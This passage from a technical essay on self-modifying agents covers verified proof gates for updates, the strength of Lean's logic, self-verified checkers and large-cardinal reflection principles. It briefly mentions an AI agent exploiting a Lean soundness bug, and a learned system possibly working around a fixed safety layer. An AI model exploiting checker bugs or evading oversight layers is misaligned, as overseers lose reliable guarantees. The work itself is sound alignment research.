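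The parent cannot prove Line(V), even by a route that avoids step 5, if the system accepts updates from outside, as operating systems usually do, and the gate does not limit proof length. If T were inconsistent, there would be a proof of Safe(Bad). Someone could submit Bad with this proof, the gate would install it, and Bad would overwrite the file. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that if Line(V) is true, then T is consistent. If T also proved Line(V), it would prove its own consistency. A consistent T therefore does not prove Line(V) for any such version, and this gate would reject even an exact copy of the running version.

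T can prove that if T is consistent, the whole line is safe. Someone who adds the consistency of T as an axiom can then prove Line for version 1. But if the gate used this stronger theory, the same problem would arise for that theory. Fallenstein and Kumar likewise have to assume more outside the checker's logic than inside it.

The 2013 agent needed something like Line(V) because its goal covered everything that happened after it built a successor, including what later generations did. With a fixed gate, the parent has to prove only Safe(V), and the people who designed the system take responsibility for the rest. This may explain a disagreement in the Open Philanthropy reviews. One reviewer suggested that a modular agent could improve some parts of itself as long as those parts kept certain weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't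 help. MIRI wanted to understand how a reasoner could trust its own kind of reasoning, whereas a fixed gate lets the system work without that understanding.

The obstacle can also appear before any replacement. Suppose version 3 may rearrange the disk in any way that it has first proved in T will leave the protected file alone. To prove Safe for this version, the parent has to show that the conclusions of these later proofs are true, which again requires reflection.

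The designers could also send these actions through the fixed gate. The parent would then only have to prove that version 3 never rearranges the disk without the gate's approval, and the people outside would supply the reflection principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) discusses a requirement of this kind, that an AI must attach a safety proof to each action. Checking stays fast, but the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker.

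### What a fixed gate gives up

Soon after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper appeared, one reader suggested a similar design in which every agent would act only on proofs of safety in one theory and build only agents with the same restrictions. The reader noted that no agent in the line could improve its basic logic, and asked whether this was too serious a drawback.

A successor could still have a better learning algorithm, a faster planner or a more efficient way of sorting data. It could also contain a new theorem prover and use axioms stronger than T in its own mathematical work, but it could not use those axioms to get an update past the checker.

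In principle, a fixed theory T rules out some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in T and overwrites the protected file if it finds one. If T is consistent, this program is safe, but T cannot prove that it is safe. Nobody needs this program, but a version that contains a new gate can have the same problem, because its safety may also depend on the consistency of T. A fixed gate therefore cannot approve some programs that might be useful to a self-improving system.

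A fixed checker also has practical drawbacks. If someone invents a much faster checker or a shorter proof format, the gate cannot switch to it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* points out that limiting a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes reduces its capacity for self-improvement. If the system instead has to stop after every change until a checker has verified it, the system is unavailable during each check.

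A fixed checker also keeps its bugs. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers repaired several soundness bugs in 2026, including one that an OpenAI agent had used to derive a contradiction. No version of the operating system could fix such a bug in its own gate. The people in charge could fix it from outside, but they would then have to verify the new gate and restart the induction from a new version 1. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often they expect to do it and whether they will still understand the system well enough to do it.

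Some people interested in AI alignment would accept a fixed part of this kind. One suggestion is to keep a "meta level" of a learning system fixed while the rest becomes very powerful, which might make it easier to prove that the system has desirable properties. One worry is that nobody understands what a large learned system computes, so it might contain a process that works to get around the fixed level. A proof of Safe rules out every route in the mathematical model, whatever the learned part is doing, but not routes that the model leaves out, which a more capable successor might be better at finding.

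Researchers who worked on the Löbian obstacle had another reason to want more than a fixed checker. A proof about the code can cover a property like "never overwrites this file", which resembles the drone's rules of engagement in Soares and Fallenstein's comparison. If the successor is more like their AI general, a proof that it is safe may have to include a proof that it reasons correctly, and the parent would be back at line 2 of the 2013 argument.

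## How strong is Lean's logic, and how much of its own soundness can it prove?

A fixed gate relies on the logical assumption that Lean's theory is consistent. Lean cannot prove this if it is true, but logicians have compared the theory with ZFC and found it stronger because of the way it sorts types into universes.

### Universes and inaccessible cardinals

In Lean, the number 7 has the type `Nat`, `Nat` has the type `Type`, `Type` has the type `Type 1`, `Type 1` has the type `Type 2`, and so on. `Type` and the types above it are called universes. Lean needs an endless series of them because a universe that contained itself would lead to a contradiction, much as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves does in naive set theory. A separate universe for propositions, `Prop`, is at the bottom.

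If one of these universes contains the types A and B, it also contains the type of functions from A to B, as well as the types of pairs, lists, trees and most other things people build from A and B. A set closed under all these constructions has to be extremely large, and inaccessible cardinals provide such sets.

A cardinal is the size of a set. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if every set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and every union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is also smaller than κ. If such a κ exists, the sets that can be built in fewer than κ stages form a model of ZFC, meaning that all of ZFC's axioms hold when "set" refers only to them. A theory with a model is consistent, so ZFC plus "there is an inaccessible cardinal" proves that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so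 it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

Let ZFCₙ be ZFC plus the axiom "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals". ZFCₙ₊₁ proves that ZFCₙ is consistent, because the sets of rank below the (n + 1)th inaccessible cardinal form a model of ZFC that contains the first n. Let ZFC* be ZFC plus these axioms for every finite n.

ZFC* is weaker than ZFC with the single axiom "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals". ZFC with the single axiom proves that every ZFCₙ has a model. A contradiction in ZFC* would use only finitely many axioms from the list, so it would already be a contradiction in some ZFCₙ. ZFC with the single axiom therefore proves ZFC* consistent, and a consistent ZFC* cannot prove the single axiom. Similarly, the theory T+ω in the descending chain proved reflection for each T+n but not for all of them in one statement.

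### Sets in Lean and Lean in sets

In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to build set theory inside a type theory like Lean's. The idea, which goes back to Peter Aczel, is to represent a set as a tree. In Lean it takes two lines:

```lean
inductive SET : Type 1
  | sup (A : Type) (f : A → SET) : SET
```

A tree consists of a type A and a function f that assigns a smaller tree to each term of A. The tree represents a set, and the smaller trees are its elements. If A has no terms, the tree represents the empty set. If A has one term and f sends it to the empty set, the tree represents the set whose only element is the empty set. Two trees represent the same set if every element of each matches an element of the other. `SET` belongs to `Type 1` because A can be any type in `Type`.

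Lean can prove ZFC's axioms for these trees. Most of the proofs need nothing special, but the proof of replacement needs Lean's axiom of choice. Replacement is the axiom that if every element of a set has exactly one partner, the partners form a set. To build that set as a tree, Lean needs a function from elements to partners, and it can't get one from a proof that each partner exists without using choice. With more universes, Lean can also build trees that contain inaccessible cardinals. *CIC + EM + Con(ZF)* (Carneiro 2026) summarizes the earlier work as showing that n + 2 universes above `Prop` are enough for ZFCₙ. Any contradiction in ZFC* would therefore lead to one in Lean.

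In his 2019 master's thesis, Mario Carneiro worked in the opposite direction and interpreted Lean's types as sets. A false proposition becomes the empty set, a true one becomes a set with one element, and the universes become the sets below larger and larger inaccessible cardinals. A proof of P becomes an element of the set for P, so a false proposition has no proof. Any one proof involves only finitely many universes, so ZFCₙ can interpret it if n is large enough.

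Werner's and Carneiro's results together imply that Lean's theory is consistent exactly when ZFC* is. *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's later paper about the program of that name, states the assumption as n inaccessible cardinals for each finite n, which is the list. Other authors sometimes write "infinitely many inaccessible cardinals" when they mean the same list.

The thesis describes the logic of Lean 3. Lean 4 added features that affect the theory, such as more flexible inductive types and a rule that makes any structure equal to the tuple of its parts. Carneiro says the old soundness proof therefore no longer applies directly, although work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

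Carneiro also found an error in the thesis's proof of unique typing, the claim that any two types of the same term are equal by Lean's rules. The consistency result still holds, because one can build the model without unique typing.

### Lean and set theory agree about numbers

Two theories can be equiconsistent, meaning that each is consistent if the other is, and still prove different things. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of ZFC and ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent". Like PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the second theory is consistent if the first one is, but it proves a falsehood, so a proof in it would persuade nobody. Werner's and Carneiro's results, taken only as statements about consistency, don't rule out that Lean's theory also proves falsehoods.

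Bresolin and Mamino's October 2026 paper rules this out for a large class of statements, those of second-order arithmetic, which can quantify over natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Lean proves such a statement exactly when ZFC* does.

Bresolin and Mamino write "infinitely many" inaccessible cardinals, but each step of their proof uses ZFCₙ for some large enough n, so the theorem is about ZFC*. If ZFC* is consistent, the theorem would fail for ZFC with the single axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. That theory proves that ZFC* is consistent, which is a statement about numbers. If Lean also proved it, some ZFCₙ would too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which no consistent ZFCₙ can do.

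The theorem also depends on how φ is translated. In set theory, the usual choice is to let 0 be the empty set and each later number be the set of all smaller numbers, and in Lean it is to use `Nat`. With less natural choices, the theorem can fail. For example, Lean can build a model of ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent", and one of the objects that serve as numbers in that model "codes" a contradiction in ZFC, but Lean proves that no term of `Nat` does. Bresolin and Mamino therefore insist on the translations that users of each system would recognize.

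**From set theory to Lean.** Suppose ZFC* proves φ. The proof uses finitely many axioms, so some ZFCₙ proves φ. By Werner's construction, Lean proves that φ holds in a suitable type of trees. Bresolin and Mamino carry this result over to `Nat` by matching each term of `Nat` with the tree for the same number, and each set of natural numbers with the tree for the same set. The matching is one-to-one and respects addition and multiplication, so an induction on the structure of φ shows that φ holds for the trees exactly when it holds for `Nat`. They formalized this transfer from trees to `Nat` in Lean.

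**From Lean to set theory.** Suppose Lean proves φ. Carneiro's model interprets the proof as an element of the set for φ, and for some n, ZFCₙ can carry out this interpretation. Bresolin and Mamino show that the model interprets Lean's natural numbers as a copy of the usual ones. By another induction on φ, the set for φ has an element exactly when φ is true in the ordinary set-theoretic sense, so ZFCₙ proves φ. This direction has a written proof but has not been formalized.

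### Reading a Lean safety proof

Lean's equiconsistency with ZFC* was already enough for the safety property in the operating system example. If ZFC* is consistent, so is Lean's theory, and Lean never proves Safe(V) for a version V that breaks the rules.

Bresolin and Mamino's theorem matters for claims that no finite run could refute, such as "the system eventually answers every request". Their example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose a mathematician who accepts ZFC* sees a Lean proof of the conjecture. By the theorem, ZFC* also proves the conjecture, so the mathematician should accept it. Knowing only that Lean is consistent would not be enough to conclude that the conjecture is true.

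The same holds for someone who reads a Lean proof that an updated system always answers. This reader needs an opinion only about what ZFC* proves about numbers, not a separate one about Lean's type theory. Programs, inputs and finite runs can all be coded as numbers, so second-order arithmetic covers most claims about software. It does not cover claims about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, which a mathematical model of a machine's surroundings might include.

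The theorem assumes that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Users can add others, and a feature called `reduceBool` lets the kernel accept the result of running compiled code. That code can call outside programs whose behavior has no connection to Lean's logic. Carneiro calls the feature "unsound by design", and a gate would have to reject proofs that depend on it.

A skeptical reader might prefer an actual set-theoretic proof. Bresolin and Mamino suggest that a program could translate Lean proofs about numbers into Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory. Someone would first have to formalize Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, and Bresolin and Mamino are not sure the translator would be practical.

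### The descending chain inside Lean

Lean can prove that quite strong theories are consistent. In September 2026 Carneiro published a Lean proof, about 2,000 lines long, that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent. The proof uses only `Prop` and two universes above it. It doesn't use Lean's axiom of choice, and assumes only that every proposition is either true or false. Logicians had expected Lean without choice to be much weaker than ZF, because of the problem with replacement. Carneiro solves that problem by showing that either the trees satisfy replacement or some smaller collection of them is a model of ZF.

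Lean can do something similar for parts of itself. Let Lean[n] be Lean restricted to `Prop` and n universes above it. In an online discussion that Rute (2024), in *Theory of Lean with n universes*, began, Carneiro described such a restriction as a kernel that stops with an error whenever it meets a universe above the limit. He also said there that ZFC with 8 inaccessible cardinals proves that Lean with 8 universes is consistent. A chain of successors follows from combining this with the other results:

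1. ZFCₙ proves that Lean[n] is consistent.
2. Lean[n+2] proves every statement about numbers that ZFCₙ proves, by Werner's construction and Bresolin and Mamino's transfer to `Nat`.
3. "Lean[n] is consistent" is a statement about numbers, so Lean[n+2] proves it.

Carneiro warned that the count in such comparisons may be off by one, so a cautious designer would leave an extra universe between generations. None of these results is about successors, so applying them here is an inference, but it gives the abstract chain of theories from 2013 a concrete form.

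Suppose a parent that can use Lean[12] wants to build a successor that acts on its own proofs in Lean[10]. The parent can prove that Lean[10] is consistent. It can therefore prove that every safety claim of the form "no finite run breaks the rules" is true if Lean[10] proves it, which is the reflection principle the parent needs. The successor can then approve one that uses Lean[8], followed by Lean[6], Lean[4] and Lean[2]. The Lean[2] successor has roughly the strength of ZFC, and the chain is close to its end.

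A designer could start with many more universes. Lean's real kernel is limited to about two million (around 2²¹), because a computer can represent only finitely many. Dropping two at a time would allow about a million generations. Most generations would lose nothing that mathematicians use, since Rute and Kevin Buzzard mention only four or five universes for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

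The steps could also be much smaller than a universe. One could add to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is consistent, then the axiom that this new theory is consistent, and so on. Carneiro points out that ZFC with a single inaccessible cardinal is already stronger than every theory in this series. A designer could therefore fit many generations between one universe and the next, although the chain would still be finite.

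For the gate to limit universes, the kernel itself would have to enforce the limit, because the text of a proof may not mention every universe used in checking it. François Dorais, another participant in the discussion, worried that the kernel might use higher universes while checking a proof that doesn't mention them. Carneiro replied that his count includes every universe in the full derivation of the proof's type, including the steps where the kernel compares two types.

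For each n, Lean with all its universes proves that Lean[n] is consistent. If Lean is consistent, though, it cannot prove the single statement that Lean[n] is consistent for all n. Any contradiction in Lean would use finitely many universes and so would appear in some Lean[n], which makes that statement equivalent to Lean's own consistency. A parent that uses all of Lean could therefore approve a successor limited to a million universes, but not one with the same theory as itself.

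### What "verified in itself" means

Several research groups have used a proof assistant to verify its own checker. This need not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because "verified" can mean either that the program implements the logic, accepting a proof only if the logic's rules allow it, or that the logic is consistent.

The induction for the fixed gate used the first claim in step 4 and the second in step 5. Gödel's theorem limits only what a theory can prove about consistency. To prove that a program implements a logic, one compares the program's code with the logic's rules, and the comparison can succeed even if the rules are inconsistent.

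A proof of this kind is a good way to expose programming mistakes. It doesn't protect against an inconsistent logic, because such a logic would also prove its checker correct. A flaw in the checker could also let through a faulty proof of the checker's correctness.

John Harrison's 2006 work on HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, dealt with both claims. HOL Light's kernel is only about 400 lines long. Harrison modeled it in detail in HOL Light's own logic and proved that the model derives only statements that are true in a set-theoretic sense. The model left out the rules for making new definitions. It was also separate from the kernel's actual OCaml code, so anyone relying on the result had to assume that the code and the model agree.

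Harrison got around Gödel's theorem by making the logic being verified weaker than the logic doing the proving. In ordinary HOL Light, he proved the consistency of a version without the axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the full logic consistent, he added an axiom to HOL Light stating that a certain larger infinite size exists, so this proof depends on that axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar's later reflection principle for HOL4 also needs a stronger assumption.

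The MetaRocq project has built a type checker for Rocq, inside Rocq, and proved that it accepts only correctly typed terms and never rejects one. Carneiro notes that the checker cannot yet check Rocq's standard library, because it lacks some of Rocq's features.

MetaRocq's proof assumes normalization, meaning that simplifying a well-typed term always ends. The checker compares types by simplifying them, so without normalization it might run forever. Normalization also implies that Rocq's core logic is consistent, because an axiom-free proof of falsehood would simplify to a term in a basic form, and the type for falsehood has no such terms. Rocq therefore cannot prove normalization for its whole logic if that logic is consistent, so the project takes normalization as an axiom.

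The proof also takes for granted the guard checker, the part of Rocq that decides whether a recursive definition is acceptable. Carneiro mentions that guard checking has caused soundness bugs. This second assumption is about a program and its rules, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proving more of it.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a type checker for Lean, written in Lean. It was the first complete one for Lean 4 apart from the official kernel, which is written in C++. Lean4Lean does the same things in the same order as the official kernel, so most bugs in one are also in the other. A proof that Lean4Lean is correct would therefore be strong evidence that the C++ kernel is correct, though not a proof.

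In Carneiro's test, Lean4Lean checked all of Mathlib and the libraries it depends on in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel. He attributes most of the difference to Lean's compiler.

Lean4Lean could not assume normalization, as MetaRocq does, because Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a construction that makes simplification run forever in Lean's logic. Lean4Lean limits itself to 1,000 nested calls of its main functions and stops with an error if it needs more. The limit is high enough for everything in Mathlib. If the checker stops early, the gate doesn't install the successor, which is inconvenient but safe.

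The verification exposed a serious bug in the official kernel. To save time, Lean stores some facts about each expression, including whether it contains certain variables, in a few bits. If an expression was too deeply nested for those bits, Lean printed an error message but carried on with the value 0, which means "no variables". Carneiro found the bug when he tried and failed to prove the shortcut correct. He then worked out how an expression nested about 16 million levels deep could make Lean treat `Prop` and `Type` as the same universe.

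Lean's developers changed the program so that it crashes instead. But the old definition is still visible to Lean's logic, so Carneiro's proof currently relies on an assumption about that definition which is not strictly true. No running program can reach the cases where the assumption fails.

As of 2026, Carneiro has proved that the main functions of Lean4Lean follow the rules of Lean's type theory, given a fixed collection of earlier definitions. The proof does not yet cover inductive types, which include `Nat` and nearly every data type in ordinary programs. It also omits a function every kernel needs, the one that adds a new definition or theorem to the collection. Unlike the consistency result, the correctness proof relies on some form of unique typing, which is still a conjecture.

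More work could close these gaps, since they all concern whether the program implements the logic, not whether the logic is consistent. In *Lean4Lean*, the abstract of a January 2026 talk, Carneiro noted that nobody had formalized the proof that Lean's logic is sound. He plans to formalize it in Lean with a large-cardinal assumption added. The completed proof would show that Lean is consistent if the assumption is true, but a consistent Lean could not prove the assumption itself.

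## What must be assumed if a successor may replace the checker?

A fixed gate rejects every version that contains a faster proof checker, even when the new checker is correct. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for a 2009 dissertation, instead lets its user replace the proof checker while the program is running, after proving a theorem about the replacement.

### Milawa's rule

Milawa starts as about 2,000 lines of Lisp code, including an initial proof checker. This checker accepts only proofs that spell out every basic step of the logic, so the proofs get very long. Someone rewriting a formula with a few known equations, for example, would prefer a checker that accepts the whole rewriting as one step.

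Any function that a user defines in Milawa's logic is also a Lisp program that the computer can run. A user can therefore define a new checker, prove theorems about it and then run it. The initial checker has a definition in the logic too, so a theorem can compare the two. Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2014), use the name "fidelity claim" for the theorem that Milawa requires before it switches:

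For every formula φ, if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that the initial checker accepts.

Let □φ mean that the initial checker accepts some proof of φ, and □′φ that the new one does. The fidelity claim is then □′φ → □φ. The user proves it by showing how to expand each new kind of step into basic steps. Löb's theorem restricts proofs of □φ → φ, so it doesn't apply to this claim, which is about what the checkers accept and not whether φ is true. If the new checker is an exact copy of the initial one, the claim is trivial.

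After a series of such replacements, Milawa has a checker that treats rewriting, case splitting and generalization as single steps.

The gate in the operating system example could use the same rule. Besides the proof of Safe for a new version, it would require either an unchanged checker or a proof of the fidelity claim. The person outside then also has to prove by induction that every version's checker accepts only what T proves. Suppose this is true of version n, and version n + 1 has a new checker. The old checker accepted a proof of the fidelity claim, so T proves the claim. If the claim is also true, the new checker accepts only what T proves. As before, only the person outside has to go from "T proves it" to "it is true".

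This time, though, the consistency of T is not enough. The fidelity claim is that a proof exists, which no finite search can refute. Let T be the earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". T proves that PA proves everything, and therefore that T does too. So T proves the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts any text as a proof of anything. The gate would install this checker and then accept every update.

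A designer can avoid this by requiring an explicit translation, a program that turns each new proof into an old one within a number of steps calculated from the proof's length. If the translation failed, a finite calculation would show it, so the consistency of T would again be enough.

Milawa's rule never permits a stronger logic. If the new checker also accepted the axiom "T is consistent", the fidelity claim would imply that T proves its own consistency, which a consistent T does not do. The claim would be false, so a sound T would not prove it.

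The successor can therefore get shorter proofs and faster checking, but no new theorems. The practical benefit is unclear. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 survey by John Harrison, who found no evidence that such methods had ever made a kind of proof feasible that wasn't already, though some of the speed-ups were large. They add that a related technique in Coq was later instrumental in the formal proof of the four-color theorem.

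### What Myreen and Davis proved about Milawa

Davis's replacement proofs show that the final checker is as trustworthy as the initial one. According to *MILAWA*, a page in the manual of the related prover ACL2, the initial checker's correctness was at some level an assumption. Myreen and Davis replaced that assumption with a proof in HOL4. They proved that everything provable in Milawa's logic is true, that the checker's 2,000 lines of Lisp follow the logic, and that the program running the Lisp code does so correctly, down to its x86 machine code.

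In their final theorem, Myreen and Davis proved that, whatever the input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. This covers every replacement of the checker that a user could make, because they proved that each replacement preserves the property that the current checker accepts only formulas provable in the logic. They also had to rule out a replacement checker that simply printed the word "THEOREM" in front of a false formula. A checker can't do this, because functions that users define in the logic have no access to the printing command.

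HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL is much stronger. Milawa's logic is about numbers, symbols and pairs, and its most powerful rule is induction up to the ordinal ε₀. HOL4 proves that there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀, which justifies the rule.

Myreen and Davis found two minor bugs in Milawa but no soundness bugs. One of the two let users define functions with malformed parameter lists. They saw no way to derive a falsehood from it, but it could probably have caused unpredictable behavior on an ordinary Lisp system.

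### Leaving the level open

A more general gate would allow any change to the replacement mechanism, as long as the parent proves that the new version, including its mechanism for later updates, is safe. The parent then has to show that the updates the successor proves safe really are safe, which requires a reflection principle.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) suggest a partial way round this, called parametric polymorphism. In programming, the term describes code that works on any type of data, such as a function that reverses a list without looking at its items. Similarly, the agent reasons without knowing its level in the tower of theories T+0, T+1, T+2 and so on. The parent's level must still be higher than the successor's, but both can use the same axioms and rule because neither specifies its level.

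One way to write this down is to add a symbol κ to T, standing for some unspecified whole number, along with an axiom for each formula φ:

if κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)

Here □ means "the new theory proves", so the axioms refer to the theory that contains them. If φ is a plain falsehood, the axiom for φ amounts to "if κ > 0, this theory is consistent". That doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the theory does not prove that κ > 0.

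If T is sound, the axioms are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, they have no content. If they are true when κ is 6, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is 6, which is exactly what the axioms mean when κ is 7.

The theory's drawbacks come from the possibility that κ is 0. If we replace κ with 0 throughout a proof of a statement that doesn't mention κ, the new axioms become trivial and we get a proof in T. The parent may be able to prove "the next κ updates will be safe", but it can prove "every update will be safe" only if that is already provable in T. The parent's goal therefore has to mention κ.

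Assuming that κ is large doesn't help for long, because it leads to the same descending chain. If the parent assumes that κ is at least 5, it can trust a successor that assumes κ is at least 4, which can trust one that assumes κ is at least 3, and so on.

Ordinary proof assistants also don't have axioms about κ. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a later version of the idea, model polymorphism, which works in plain HOL. It replaces κ and its axioms with a hypothesis about how many inaccessible cardinals there are. It is called model polymorphism, roughly, because the proof uses a different model of HOL for each number.

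### A reflection principle in HOL4

The construction requires two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic that HOL4's users work in. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic within outer HOL, in which formulas and proofs are data. For example, `Suc x` in outer HOL is a number, the one that comes after x. Its inner counterpart is a piece of syntax, consisting of a constant with the name "Suc" next to a variable with the name "x". The aim is to show that if inner HOL proves the inner copy of φ, then φ is true. This takes two steps:

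1. **Soundness.** Kumar and colleagues had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. A model needs a supply of sets, so outer HOL has to have a type, μ, whose members behave like sets.
2. **Matching meanings.** Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that constructs a model in which the inner words mean the same as the outer ones. Each number, list or other object gets its own stand-in among the members of μ. Given φ, the program produces a HOL4 proof that the inner copy of φ is true in this model exactly when φ is true.

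MIRI's *New paper* describes the most important difficulty that was not obvious from the earlier theory. HOL's definitions can apply to any type, so "the empty list" has a separate meaning for lists of numbers, lists of lists and so on. The model must give the right meaning to every instance that φ uses.

The cost of the reflection principle is the type μ. HOL cannot prove that a type this large exists, since it could then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that μ has the size of an inaccessible cardinal and is larger than HOL's basic infinite type. A smaller μ would be enough, but set theorists have long studied inaccessible cardinals, so the assumption is easier to judge. For any φ that doesn't mention μ, HOL4 then proves:

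if μ is inaccessible and larger than the basic infinite type, then □φ → φ

where □ means "inner HOL proves". HOL4 proves this even when φ is false. In that case it just means that, under the assumption about μ, inner HOL doesn't prove φ.

### Why one inaccessible cardinal is not enough

A parent that assumes an inaccessible cardinal can use this theorem to trust a successor's proofs. To trust its own successor in the same way, the successor must also assume an inaccessible cardinal in its proof. But the parent's theorem covers only proofs from HOL's ordinary axioms, which don't provide one.

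Fallenstein and Kumar consider applying the theorem to the formula "if μ is inaccessible, then ψ". Because this formula mentions μ, their program requires μ to be smaller than itself. If the formula uses another type, ν, the proof works, but its conclusion depends on two inaccessible cardinals, ν and a larger μ, while the successor assumed only one. Repeating the construction lets a parent that assumes n + 1 inaccessible cardinals trust proofs that assume n.

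The assumption LCA, for "large-cardinal assumption", keeps count of them:

- LCA 0 P means that P is at least as large as HOL's basic infinite type.
- LCA (t + 1) P means that P is inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset Q for which LCA t Q is true.

LCA 3 μ, for example, describes three inaccessible sizes, the largest of which is μ. From here on, LCA t is short for LCA t μ.

The safety property also has a number in it. Safe t v means that version v, and any later versions it lets in, behave safely for t updates. Safe 0 v is only about v itself, up to its first replacement. Before installing v, the gate requires a proof in inner HOL of this statement:

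for all t, LCA t → Safe t v

Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves the matching reflection principle in HOL4. For every v, if inner HOL proves the statement above, then:

for all t, LCA (t + 1) → Safe t v

The proof assumed t inaccessible cardinals, and the person relying on the proof has to assume t + 1. To see why this is affordable, suppose that the parent wants to install a version v that has a gate with the same rule. It can prove the required statement by treating two cases:

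- For t = 0, it proves Safe 0 v from v's code.
- For t + 1, it assumes LCA (t + 1). If v installs some version w, v's gate has accepted a proof about w, and the reflection principle gives Safe t w. So v is safe until the replacement, and the versions after it are safe for t more updates. Together these facts are Safe (t + 1) v.

This proves "for all t, LCA t → Safe t v", which is exactly what the gate requires. The new gate can use a different checker or proof format from the old one, as long as the parent can prove that the new checker accepts only valid proofs.

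### Two updates

Suppose version 1 of the operating system installs version 2, which has a faster checker, and version 2 installs version 3, which has a redesigned gate. The owner wants to know that the protected file will stay safe through both updates.

| Version | Updates still to cover | Inaccessible cardinals assumed | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Safe 2 v₁ |
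| 2 | 1 | 1 | Safe 1 v₂ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Safe 0 v₃ |

The owner assumes LCA 2. Version 1 behaves well until it installs version 2, and it installs version 2 only because its gate has accepted a proof of "for all t, LCA t → Safe t v₂". With t = 1, the reflection principle lets the owner derive Safe 1 v₂ from LCA 2. This step uses up one inaccessible cardinal, but it leaves one fewer update to cover.

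Version 1's gate accepted a proof that uses the same reasoning one level down. In the case t = 1, this proof assumes LCA 1. Version 2 installs version 3 only after accepting a proof about it, so the reflection principle, now with t = 0, gives Safe 0 v₃. No inaccessible cardinals are left, but none are needed, because Safe 0 v₃ follows from version 3's code.

The number 2 doesn't appear in any of the versions. Each proof covers every t, so version 3 has the same logic and the same rule as version 1 and can keep installing updates. If the owner wants a guarantee for a thousand updates, the same proof provides it, assuming LCA 1000. In the descending chain of theories, by contrast, the agents themselves lost mathematical strength.

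### The price

A guarantee for t updates requires t inaccessible cardinals. For any particular t, ZFC plus "there are at least t inaccessible cardinals" is enough. A guarantee that covers every finite t at once requires μ to satisfy LCA t for all t, so μ must be an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals below it.

Fallenstein and Kumar mention a much stronger but well-known axiom that provides this, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal. An inaccessible cardinal κ is Mahlo if every closed, unbounded set of ordinals below κ contains an inaccessible cardinal. A set is unbounded if, for every ordinal below κ, it has a larger member, and closed if it contains every limit of its members that lies below κ. A Mahlo cardinal κ therefore has κ inaccessible cardinals below it. Fallenstein and Kumar use this weaker property as the definition.

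The owner can assume less if the rule is one that a finite run could break, such as never overwriting a file. Safe t v₁ is then a claim that a consistent theory proves only if it is true, and ZFC with t inaccessible cardinals proves it. So if ZFC with t inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every finite t, version 1 is safe for any finite number of updates, whether or not inaccessible cardinals exist. Lean's theory is consistent if and only if all these theories are.

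### Is this tiling?

Unlike the 2013 agent, each generation in Fallenstein and Kumar's design can approve a successor with the same logic and the same rule, or even an exact copy of itself, and there is no last generation.

But every generation proves only that the successor is safe for t updates if there are t inaccessible cardinals. No generation proves that even one exists. The 2013 agent would still be stuck, because its rule requires a proof that the outcome is acceptable without any assumption about cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar's gate gets further because the people who wrote its rule were willing to accept the conditional statement. They must themselves believe that large cardinals exist, or at least that the theories that assume them are consistent.

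The designers can't give the agents the assumption "LCA t for all t" as an axiom. If the gate's logic were HOL plus this assumption, the parent would need a reflection principle for that stronger logic, and therefore a still larger cardinal. So the design relies on the assumption to make tiling possible, but the assumption has to stay outside the agents' logic. It may still be reasonable to believe, since every proof starts from unproved axioms and people already accept HOL's axiom that an infinite set exists.

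The design also suits some goals better than others. In the procrastination paradox, for example, the goal is to press a button at some time, so "Safe t v" would become "someone presses the button within t updates". The gate requires a proof for every t, including 0, so each version has to press the button before it is replaced. This stops the agents from putting the task off forever, but it also stops a version from leaving the task to a successor that would have done it.

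### The agent that was planned

Fallenstein and Kumar intended to build a self-modifying agent that reasons in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a $36,750 grant for a toy model. The agent would operate in Botworld, a grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. Like the agent Fallenstein and Soares analyzed, it would have a suggester and a verifier, and would rewrite itself into a new agent with the same two parts after proving the new agent safe. "Safe" could mean, for instance, that a certain robot survives.

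*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) reported that by January 2017 there was a formal description of Botworld in HOL4, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. The difficulties it described were in the engineering. The agent has to run the current suggester program, but running new code in a verified way was still a research problem, so Kumar and Fallenstein pasted the suggester's code into the agent's. The suggester's proofs also have to include a copy of Botworld, the agent's utility function and the apparatus of model polymorphism. That many definitions slowed down the program that proves reflection principles.

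Kumar and Fallenstein thought building the agent looked possible but would take about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it depended on. Nobody seems to have finished it.

### Proving nothing new or proving nothing false

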